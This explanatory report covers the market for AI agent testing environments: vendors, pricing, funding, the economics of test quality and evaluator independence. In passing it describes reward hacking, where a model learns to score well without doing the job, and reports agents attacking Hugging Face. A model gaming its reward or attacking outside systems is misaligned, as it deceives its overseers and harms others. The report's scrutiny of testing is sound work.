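# Commercial incentives in the market for AI agent testing environments

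## What is sold, who buys it and why quality is hard to see

An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. A customer-service agent, for instance, might read an email, look up an order, change a record and reply. A mistake at any step can cost money or expose private data, so companies test agents in simulated settings before connecting them to live systems. A testing environment consists of a simulated setting, the tasks the agent attempts in it and a way to score its attempts. Some companies build their own environments, while others buy them from vendors, many of which are start-ups only a few years old.

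The buyers are developers, who build AI models and agents, and deployers, who use agents in their own business. Developers use much of what they buy for reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model on its scores to make successful behaviour more likely. The trade press tends to call all the products "RL environments", whatever the buyer uses them for.

To rely on a test result, a deployer or regulator has to know whether the environment was good enough to support it. Even a buyer who has used the environment finds this hard to judge.

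### One refund, from starting state to reset

Suppose a shop wants an agent to handle refunds. Practicing on the real payment system would cost money, so a vendor builds a digital twin, a working copy of that system. It has a database of orders and customers, and a refund function that accepts and refuses the same requests as the original. The twin runs inside a sandbox, a computing space isolated so that nothing the agent does there can affect real systems. The passwords in the sandbox don't work outside it, and a refund only changes a number in a copied ledger.

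Each run begins from a fixed starting state. Say the ledger holds 200 orders. In one, a customer paid $80 for two items, and the $30 item arrived broken. The shop's policy is to refund only damaged items, within 30 days, and to send anything over $100 to a supervisor. The task is to handle a message from this customer, who wants the full $80 back. The agent looks up the order, opens the policy, calls the refund function and writes a reply. In some products, a second AI model plays the customer and argues with the agent.

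Then the grader decides whether the agent succeeded. A grader can be a program, a model or a person. A simple program would compare the final ledger with the correct one, which shows a single refund of $30 to the original card and no changes to the other 199 orders. A language model might also check the agent's reply against a list of criteria. The software records the score, restores the starting state and begins the next run, often on the same task, since an agent may behave differently the second time.

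Any of these parts can be defective without the score looking odd. The copied refund function might accept a request that the real one would refuse. A grader that checks only the final ledger will pass an agent that opened forty other customers' card details before reaching the right answer. At least one vendor advertises a remedy for this grading problem. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, the San Francisco start-up Plato copies the software and tasks of jobs such as customer support and accounting, and checks both the end result and the steps the agent took to reach it.

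### The products

The simplest product is a copy of business software. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes vendors that hire overseas developers to reproduce the screens of sites such as DoorDash, the food-delivery service, for agents to click through. The trade calls these copies "UI gyms". Other vendors copy more complicated products, such as Slack or Salesforce. A buyer can combine several copies so that, for example, an agent receives a change request on Slack halfway through a coding task. Deeptune, one of the better-known vendors, spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications, according to Foody (2026) in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*. Foody runs Mercor, which bought Deeptune.

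A digital twin of one company's Salesforce reproduces that company's permissions, odd fields and half-abandoned workflows, which a generic copy of Salesforce lacks. Some vendors aim to build such twins. Nexithon Technologies' *Plurai's $13M Bet* (2026) describes how Plurai simulates a deployer's own tools and policies. Arga Labs claims to clone any online business software in under 12 hours with "100% fidelity", a figure that Pulse 2.0's *Arga Labs Raises $10 Million Seed Funding* repeats without explaining how the company measured it.

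Other vendors simulate the people an agent will deal with. Coval places simulated calls to voice agents, which can do well in a demonstration but struggle with an accent, background noise or a caller who goes off script. Dina (2026), in *Coval raises $28M to stress-test AI voice agents*, notes that Coval's founder built testing systems for Waymo's self-driving cars. The comparison with simulated driving is common in this market.

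A simulated job combines software, people and the work itself. Bespoke Labs builds mock firms with codebases, support tickets, email and Slack threads (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Plato pays professionals to recreate their own jobs. Patronus AI makes replicas of websites and internal company systems. So far these cover software engineering and finance, where it is quick to check whether the code runs or the numbers add up. Its co-founder Anand Kannappan acknowledges that success is very hard to verify in many other fields (The Next Web, 2026, *Patronus AI raises $50M to stress-test AI agents*).

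Cyber ranges are mock computer networks, with planted weaknesses, that an agent attacks or defends. Irregular and other companies run them for AI developers. The sandbox matters more here than in any other environment because the agent's task is to break into systems.

Finally, vendors sell bundled test suites, each with a fixed set of tasks, grading and sometimes a public league table. Mercor's APEX family has separate suites for accounting and software engineering. A suite lets a buyer compare several agents on equal terms. But an accounting suite measures performance on tasks the vendor considers typical of accounting, and these may have little in common with the work of the buyer's accounts department.

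Raindrop, which monitors agents after launch, now also tests proposed changes to an agent by replaying the deployer's recorded traffic. The company argues that test cases written in advance mostly catch the failures a team has already thought of (Dina, 2026, *Raindrop hits $50m in funding to catch AI agents failing in production*).

### Developers and deployers want different things

Developers are the main early customers. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* compares them to the few self-driving-car companies that once supplied most of the revenue of Scale AI, a data-labelling firm. It describes a market with few buyers and large contracts, where buyers choose vendors more by their effect on research than by formal procurement. Wing VC led Bespoke Labs' latest funding round, so it has an interest in how the market is portrayed. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel believed that Anthropic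 was working with more than a dozen vendors, often as a new company's first customer, and that OpenAI bought from fewer but spent more on data overall. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams drove the buying.

Developers mostly want training material. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at start-ups and AI developers for the research group Epoch AI. They quote a vendor's employee who put demand for training at perhaps 10 to 20 times the demand for benchmarking. Vendors do not always know which use a customer has in mind. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be "pretty hard to answer" how customers divide their use between kinds of training.

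Deployers want to know whether an agent is safe to use on their own customers and records. Coval, Plurai and Raindrop sell mainly to deployers. Mercor now sells to both groups, and Foody writes that both businesses use the same experts and evaluation methods. Most deployers may still find the tools hard to use. Gradient Flow's *What Startups Taught Me About the Next Layer of AI Infrastructure* observes that much of the current tooling suits the leading developers and unusually sophisticated AI teams, because the user has to define the environment, write the scoring and inspect the runs.

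The two purposes require different tasks. Training works by comparing successful attempts at a task with failed ones, so an agent learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2 or 3% of the time, and one suggested that a developer might discard a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. A shop about to hand its refunds over to an agent needs to measure higher success rates, such as whether the agent gets routine refunds right 99% or 99.99% of the time. A task library tuned for training will no longer include those routine refunds. A deployer offered a developer's product may still be able to use the copied software, but somebody has to write new tasks for it.

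### The size of the market

Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 vendors at the start of 2026, almost all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Investors have since put a lot of money into them. Mercor, the largest company, moved into simulated software by acquiring Deeptune (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*).

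| Company | Reported | Deal | Account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coval | 25 June 2026 | $28m Series A; $31m raised in total | Dina |
| Patronus AI | 26 June 2026 | $50m Series B; $70m in total | The Next Web |
| Bespoke Labs | 7 July 2026 | $40m across seed and Series A | Dina |
| Deeptune | 9 July 2026 | Sale to Mercor, price not public; had raised a $43m Series A in March | Lazarus |
| Arga Labs | 2026 | $10m seed | Pulse 2.0 |
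| Plato | 28 October 2026 | $16m Series A; $19m in total | Stanciuc |
| Mercor | 10 November 2026 | $750m Series D at a $20bn valuation | Foody |
| Plurai | 13 November 2026 | $13m seed | Nexithon Technologies |

Without Mercor and Deeptune, the fundraisings in the table total $157 million, which is small by the standards of AI investment in 2026. The biggest reported deal for a specialist vendor was Google's licensing and hiring deal with Mechanize, which builds environments and graders, chiefly for coding, and had announced $9.1 million in funding earlier in the year. In August, SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) relayed a Business Insider story, based on four unnamed people, that Google was discussing paying about $1.5 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Mechanize's technology and to hire some of its staff. Google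 had completed the deal by 12 September, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which also relied on Business Insider. The final price may differ from the sum discussed in August.

Revenue would be a better measure of the market than investment, but nearly all the figures come from the companies themselves. Mercor says it reached $2 billion in annual recurring revenue in June 2026. Annual recurring revenue projects recent sales over a full year, and Mercor's figure covers its whole business, including the experts it recruits to write and grade tasks. The Next Web reports that Patronus AI's revenue grew fifteenfold in a year but gives no source or starting figure, so the growth could be from almost nothing. In the same article, one of Patronus's investors claims that virtually every leading AI developer is a customer. Halluminate, a nine-person vendor of finance environments,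 has annualised revenue in the mid-eight figures, according to its chief executive in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026).

Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Anthropic may not have spent that much, but if one developer was considering it, the market is probably worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and most of the money comes from a few developers.

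### How vendors charge

Prices depend first on how much software the vendor has to copy. Kourabi and Patel put a simple website replica at about $20,000, a one-time payment that lets the developer reuse it for later models. They say OpenAI bought hundreds. A good replica of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000, according to one of Barber and Denain's interviewees. Tasks cost extra, usually $200 to $2,000 each and in rare cases $20,000. Contracts with developers are often worth six or seven figures a quarter.

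Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs roughly four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. For example, a $300,000 replica with 200 tasks at $1,000 each comes to $500,000. If those are non-exclusive prices, sole use would cost about $2 million to $2.5 million. A developer may be willing to pay that to keep rivals from training on the same material. A deployer has less reason to mind sharing a replica of Slack, but it still has reason to ask who else has seen the tasks, because an agent that has trained on a test will appear more capable than it is.

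Testing platforms for deployers tend to be priced like other business software, with a subscription, a charge for each simulated run or call, or a mix of the two. The pricing affects how thorough the testing is likely to be, because catching rare failures takes a great many runs and a per-run charge makes the buyer pay for each one. A subscription with no cap on runs removes this pressure to limit testing, but does not make the runs varied.

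### Why a buyer may never learn how good the test was

When the failures that matter are rare, a test of an AI agent is what economists call a credence good, meaning that buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it, at least not without great expense. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni described such goods and services in 1973. A buyer can judge the colour of a shirt before paying for it, and a restaurant meal after eating it. Car repair is the usual example of a credence good, because the driver can tell that the car now runs but not whether the old part needed replacing.

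Suppose the refund agent mishandles one refund in 100, and a vendor puts it through 500 independent runs. If the environment would expose every such mistake, the chance of a clean report is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7%. But the environment might expose only one mistake in 20, either because the agent fails on orders paid partly by gift card and the copied ledger contains hardly any, or because the grader does not check for refunds to the wrong card. The chance of exposing a mistake on any one run is then 1 in 2,000, and the chance of a clean report rises to 0.9995 to the power of 500, or about 78%.

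A sound agent would get a clean report from either environment. So a buyer who initially thought the agent was equally likely to be sound or to have this fault should be 99% confident that it is sound after a clean result from the strong test, but only 56% confident after one from the weak test. In both cases, the buyer sees the same report of 500 runs with no failures.

Better graders solve only part of this problem, because rare failures may not appear during testing. If an agent mishandles one refund in 1,000, 500 runs in a perfect environment will show no failures about 61% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence takes roughly 3,000 clean, independent runs. Repeating 60 tasks 50 times each gives 3,000 runs, but they are not independent. At the same failure rate, an agent that processes 20,000 refunds a month for a shop would mishandle about 20 of them.

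Live use reveals the quality of a test slowly, if at all. Customers who receive too much money, for example, seldom report it. Raindrop's chief executive, Zubin Koticha, says a failing agent "does the wrong thing convincingly at scale until someone happens to notice." Even then, the buyer cannot conclude that the test was bad, because a good test of 500 runs misses a one-in-1,000 fault more often than it finds it. A VentureBeat survey, which Plurai cites and Nexithon Technologies repeats, found that half of enterprises had launched an agent or AI feature that passed internal evaluations and then caused a failure in front of customers. Plurai sells a remedy for this problem, and the survey concerns companies' own tests rather than purchased ones. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show how many of those evaluations were badly made and how many missed the fault by chance.

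The term "credence good" fits some parts of the product better than others. Some defects are easy to see. A researcher at an AI developer told Barber and Denain that most people who clone websites produce buggy, useless ones, and an engineer can discover this in an afternoon. Developers who buy for training can also see whether the model improves, which deployers cannot. They have good reason to check, since Mechanize estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task in training, more than most tasks cost to buy. But this feedback can mislead, because a model can learn to get a high score without doing the job, which engineers call reward hacking. The scores then rise just as they would if the model had learned the work. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and one founder said that it takes "many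 many iterations" to achieve.

A deployer usually has neither the training results nor the staff to go through the transcripts. It is paying to avoid accidents, but a company with a poor test can also avoid them for a while by luck. To interpret a clean report, the deployer needs to know how likely the same test would be to catch a faulty agent. The vendor can estimate this far better than the buyer can, but whether it has any reason to do so, and to publish an unflattering answer, depends a good deal on who is paying.

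## Who pays the vendor and what the vendor stands to gain

A vendor can make a test easier or harder without falsifying anything. It chooses the tasks, sets the pass mark and decides what goes on the first page of the report. A buyer can't see all of these choices, but it can find out which result would suit the vendor, and this takes little work compared with checking the test itself.

### Five questions about a vendor

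| Question | What to ask for | Easy to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays? | The share of last year's revenue from each developer whose agents the vendor tests | Free computing and model credits are also payment |
| Who owns shares? | A list of holders, including holders of options and convertible loans | Developers' employees who invest in their own names |
| What else does the vendor sell? | Revenue by product | Training material or consulting that a bad result would help to sell |
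| Who may publish? | The wording of the clause in the vendor's contract with the developer | Whether the vendor may reveal its own contract terms |
| Who decides on renewal? | That person's name and job | Whether their bonus depends on the agent's launch |

The last question applies to deployers too. Suppose the shop's head of customer service has promised savings from the refund agent by spring, and also chooses the vendor that tests it. The shop pays for the test, but the vendor's next contract depends on someone who wants the agent to pass. The shop could have its finance or security staff choose the vendor instead.

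Some vendors can't fully disclose where their revenue comes from. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside assessors, which make the terms of the agreement confidential. A buyer can still ask for a rough answer, such as whether any one developer supplies more than a quarter of the vendor's revenue.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for mandatory disclosure of this kind, standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for staff who move between developers and auditors. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have an interest in more auditing, though disclosure rules would bind them as well.

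Evaluators and developers can have social and intellectual ties as well as financial ones, and a list of shareholders will not show them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) cites research on how far evaluators and developers' staff share social circles and ideas about which AI risks matter.

### Halluminate gains from failures

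In August 2026 Halluminate, the vendor of finance environments, published a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Halluminate tested seven leading models on the checks that precede a company acquisition. Practising deal professionals wrote and reviewed the 88 tasks, basing them on anonymised private-equity transactions. One task was to mark up a contract using a 160-file data room, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes, while the deal's terms kept changing. The best model averaged 51%. According to Shao, the models left out required changes, used the wrong method of analysis or relied on information that later messages had replaced.

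Halluminate sells training environments aimed at gaps like these. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, estimates that the environments must double in complexity roughly every six to eight months to remain useful for training the best models. A benchmark that models already passed would do little to help Halluminate sell them.

Wu's comments to Shao answer the five questions fairly clearly. Four of the five largest US developers of closed models are paying Halluminate customers. If the company's mid-eight-figure annual revenue were $50 million and came entirely from those four in equal shares, each would pay about $12 million a year. Individual researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta invested in the latest funding round. The benchmark is Halluminate's own, and the company's main product is the training material. Renewals presumably depend on whether customers' models improve. Halluminate is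 not prioritizing sales to deployers for now.

Halluminate has reason to choose hard tasks that models could learn with more training, and to mark borderline answers strictly. That doesn't mean that 51% is too low, and a client would notice the failures Shao describes. A bank considering one of these models should ask how an experienced associate scores on the same tasks under the same grader, and should read a dozen of the failed attempts. It should also be careful with later scores, because once developers have bought the training environments, both they and Halluminate gain if benchmark scores go up.

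A company that certifies agents has the opposite interest. Its customers want a pass, and a developer whose agent fails has nothing to show its own customers and may try another certifier. If the refund agent pays the right amount but opens a customer record it didn't need, a grader could reasonably record this as a failure or as a minor remark. The training vendor gains a little if the grader calls it a failure, while the certifier gains if the grader calls it a minor remark.

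A test result is more convincing when it goes against the vendor's financial interest, as with a pass from a vendor that earns money from failures, or a failure from a certifier. If one company finds the faults, sells the repair and then certifies the repaired agent, it gains from failures at first but from a pass at the end, so the buyer should have someone else do the final test.

### Investors and acquirers

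Halluminate's shareholders are typical of the market. Dina reports that Bespoke Labs' backers include people who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, as well as Jeff Dean of Google DeepMind. Stanciuc lists Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, and Gradient Ventures, a fund that Google founded, among the investors in Plato's latest round.

Researchers' shares in a vendor probably matter less to a deployer than the vendor's revenue does. A researcher with a few shares can't order the vendor to go easy on their employer's model. The conflict of interest is clearer at the developer, where a researcher who helps choose environments may own part of a company that sells them. If individual research teams drive the buying, as Kourabi and Patel believed they did at Google DeepMind, one shareholder on a team could have real influence over a contract. Developers can deal with this by keeping such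 employees out of the purchase. Deployers mainly need to know that a well-known researcher who praises a vendor may have invested in it.

An outright purchase is more serious. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, whose open-source software tests AI applications for security flaws and other failures. OpenAI said it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run agents, and would keep the open-source project going. A deployer that uses Promptfoo to compare an OpenAI agent with one from Anthropic is therefore using a tool that OpenAI has arranged to buy. The open code helps a good deal because the deployer can read the tests, change them and run them on its own machines, a check that a closed product would not offer.

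Buyers can also lose the product altogether. Humanloop, an evaluation platform for businesses, was already closing its service when Anthropic hired its founders and much of its staff in August 2025, and customers had until September to move. Google's deal with Mechanize gave it a non-exclusive licence, so the vendor's technology remained available to others, at least formally.

The prospect of being acquired may influence a vendor long before any sale. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, and that Goodfire turned it down. In November OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its outside assessors. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Still, most companies would find it hard to publish harsh findings about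 a customer that might acquire them for billions, and anyone hiring an evaluator should ask whether it has discussed being acquired by a customer.

### Two disputes that became public

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians and announced in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch did not acknowledge OpenAI's support for the project until around then, and many of the mathematicians had written problems without knowing about it.

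After complaints in January 2025, Epoch explained the arrangement in *Clarifying the creation and use of the FrontierMath benchmark* (2025). OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to about 50 that Epoch was holding back. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that Epoch had made a mistake in not being more open. He said that its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that his team had not used the problems to guide o3's development and had downloaded them only long after finalizing its training data.

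Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had reported in December. The gap has ordinary explanations. OpenAI had released a different version from the one it tested, may have allowed more computing for each problem, and had used an earlier selection of problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI cheated. But for several weeks, readers of the 25% figure did not know that OpenAI owned the test and held most of the answers. Epoch now discloses this on the benchmark's page. When it added a harder tier of 50 problems in July 2025, again with OpenAI's funding, it withheld the solutions to 20 of them from OpenAI.

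The second dispute concerned Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these contests between 243 models. They found that a few large developers could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the contest data, while the developers of 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received under 30%.

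Picking the best of many results inflates a score even if every version is equally good. Suppose 27 versions have the same true rating, and each measured rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest measured rating will then be about 20 points too high on average. In practice the versions differ, so some of the winner's lead is real.

LMArena, which runs the ranking, disputed much of the paper. It said that its policy on private testing had been public since 2024 and was open to every developer, that the paper undercounted open models, and that new votes after a model's release correct a lucky early score. But it agreed to revise how often each model appears in contests. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which has its own models in the ranking, so the critics also had a stake in it. The paper's figures on private testing still look like the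 stronger part of its case, because LMArena defended the practice rather than denying it.

LMArena became a company in 2025, raised $100 million that May and began selling evaluations to developers and other businesses in September. In January 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. The developers it ranks can now also be its customers, which was not true when Singh and colleagues collected their data.

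### What leniency is worth

OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom decline, and that payment never depends on their results. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but OpenAI can still decide whom to hire next year.

Suppose an evaluator makes a margin of $200,000 on a year's contract, and the developer has a 60% chance of renewing if the evaluator marks strictly and a 90% chance if it marks leniently. Leniency is then worth 0.3 × $200,000, or $60,000. If there is a 1% chance that the leniency comes to light, strict marking is the better choice financially only if exposure would cost the evaluator more than $60,000 ÷ 0.01, or $6 million, including fines, damages and lost business. That is 30 times the margin on the contract. If the chance of exposure were 10%, a cost of just over $600,000 would be enough.

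These figures are invented, and the evidence on how payment affects real inspectors comes from other markets. The calculation also assumes that leniency is deliberate, when much of it may consist of small decisions that seem reasonable at the time. But it shows why the chance of exposure deserves as much attention as the size of the fine. That chance is likely to be small for tests of rare failures, because even a good test misses some faults and an accident after launch is weak evidence that the evaluator was lenient.

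Evaluators can reply that the risk to their reputation makes fines unnecessary, and this argument has some merit for a large evaluator. A firm with 20 such contracts, worth $4 million a year in all, gains $1.2 million by going easy on every client. If each case has an independent 1% chance of being exposed, the chance that at least one is exposed is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. If exposure would destroy the firm, the expected loss exceeds the gain when the firm is worth more than about $6.6 million to its owners. That is less than two years of margin, so an owner who expects to be in business for a decade should grade strictly.

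A firm with three contracts gains $180,000 from leniency and has about a 3% chance of exposure. Exposure would have to cost the firm about $6.1 million, or ten years of margin, to outweigh that gain, and the firm probably isn't worth that much. Most of the vendors in Kourabi and Patel's count were about this small. Owners who hope to sell within a year or two have even less reason to protect the firm's reputation, though an acquirer might discover the leniency before the sale.

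The argument from reputation also assumes that customers leave a vendor once its failings are exposed. Deployers and the public bear most of the harm from a lenient test, but the paying customer may be the developer who benefited. Two cases suggest that a vendor can survive a public dispute with little damage. LMArena announced its $100 million funding round about three weeks after *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared, and developers still reported FrontierMath scores after the dispute over its funding. These cases don't prove that reputation has no effect, because LMArena contested the charges and had probably negotiated much of its round before the paper came out, while Epoch admitted its mistake and changed its practice.

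Both disputes also depended on public material. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper, and Singh and colleagues could analyse published contests. When a vendor sends a private test report to one deployer, outsiders have nothing to examine.

### Evaluators inside the developer

Outsiders could learn more if independent evaluators worked at the developers, as Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised evaluators "employee-like access". These evaluators examine models and safety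 practices and do not sell environments to deployers, but their terms are unusually public and are a good indication of what a developer will concede.

The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes the response from outsiders, a letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton that set out their own conditions for the two companies.

Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will attack models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developer intended) and test safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026)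 reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly but would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or a government. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Anthropic later wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. On money alone, Accenture does fairly well by this standard. If Anthropic paid it the full $1 billion in equal instalments of $200 million a year, each instalment would be about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of nearly $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. Faculty is much smaller, however, and its managers may care a great deal about the contract. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it could lose work elsewhere if a report frightened those businesses. On the other hand, a company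 that relies on Claude Code for its own programming has reason to want to know the tool's faults.

The promises about publication soon came into doubt. Two people told Reuters that both developers had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. The second measure would protect secrets but also make each evaluator more dependent on one customer.

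Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that, according to the sources, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes only secret details, and that evaluators may say when the cuts are large. It also wants time to fix problems before publication, which is a condition in the principles that Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

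The terms for outside assessors have improved since 2025. In excerpts from its earlier contracts, OpenAI required its written approval before any publication and counted the assessor's own work as OpenAI's confidential information. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, employee-like access and said that METR would publish its risk assessments. On 16 November OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, and Apollo may explain publicly what limits it worked under. Mowshowitz quotes further terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. They also bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it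 unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

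Supporters of these arrangements can argue that evaluators have to accept a developer's money and terms because only insiders see enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for inside access on the grounds that tests on a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was seeking an embedded role at the time, but its point about timing is sound, because evaluators cannot find a problem in a model they have not yet seen.

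An evaluator with inside access does not have to take payment from the lab. Transluce, a nonprofit, is accepting no money from OpenAI for its six-week pilot, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI covers only the computing, equipment and workspace. Transluce can test several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier runs. It will report which requests for further access OpenAI refused.

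Transluce works unpaid but is not fully independent of OpenAI. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, may ask for redactions and bars it from publishing results about internal-only models. The two also plan a larger assessment in early 2027, so Transluce has an interest in renewal even though no fee is involved. Its unredacted report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone above the company's managers can see what the public version leaves out.

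The argument about access is even weaker for a deployer. To test the shop's refund agent, an evaluator needs the agent, its instructions, a realistic copy of the shop's records and the logs of each run, but doesn't need to observe the model's training at the developer's office. The shop can supply most of this material itself, and can choose an evaluator that the agent's developer neither pays nor owns.

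## What other markets for testing and certification have shown

If a deployer chooses and pays its own evaluator, the evaluator has less reason to please the developer. The market for AI testing environments is too new to show whether this makes the results more accurate. Economists have studied the same question in older markets, such as bond rating and car inspection, where they can compare testers' reports with what turned out to be true.

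### Re-checking pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from the state of Gujarat in western India, which since 1996 has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The factory hires the auditor, who visits three times a year, samples the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator, which can fine or close the factory. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator to test whether different rules would make the audits more honest (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

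The ordinary audits were very inaccurate. The researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to measure the same pollutants in the same places soon after the auditors' visits. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. The auditors had put 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where a plant looks compliant without looking suspiciously clean. Only 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that band. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, but properly auditing a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors apparently didn't take all the samples.

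The experiment covered 473 plants, and the researchers randomly assigned about half of them to the new rules. These plants could no longer choose their auditor. Instead, the researchers assigned one at random and paid it a flat rate of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers re-checked a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit visit. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

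Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules in the same year reported more honestly under the new ones, so better firms joining the scheme can't explain the result. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still put 39% of particle readings in the band just under the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

Six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings, so a few very dirty plants account for much of the reduction. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The reductions came from the worst polluters, for whom Gujarat's regulator reserves its harshest penalties.

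All the new rules applied to the same plants because the sample was too small to test each one separately, so the experiment can't show which ones improved the audits. There are hints that the accuracy bonus and the re-checks both helped. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, and auditors who had recently had a client re-checked became more accurate at plants under the old rules. But the researchers did not randomise either of these, and the rules probably depend on one another. An auditor with a generous flat fee and no re-checks could keep the money and skip the sampling. If re-checks came in but plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. A regulator that copies only the central fund therefore shouldn't expect an 80% improvement.

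Re-checks should be easier for AI agents than for chimneys, because the evaluator can save a full transcript of every run. Suppose an evaluator reports 500 clean runs of the refund agent, but its grader wrongly passed ten of them. Someone else who regrades a random 100 of the transcripts has about a 90% chance of catching at least one of the ten. Re-checks could also deter leniency. Re-checking a fifth of all reports, and catching half of the lenient ones among them, would raise the chance of exposure from the 1% assumed earlier to 10%, and cut the penalty needed to about a tenth. But regrading won't reveal failures that the test environment never triggered, such as those on gift-card orders missing from the copied ledger.

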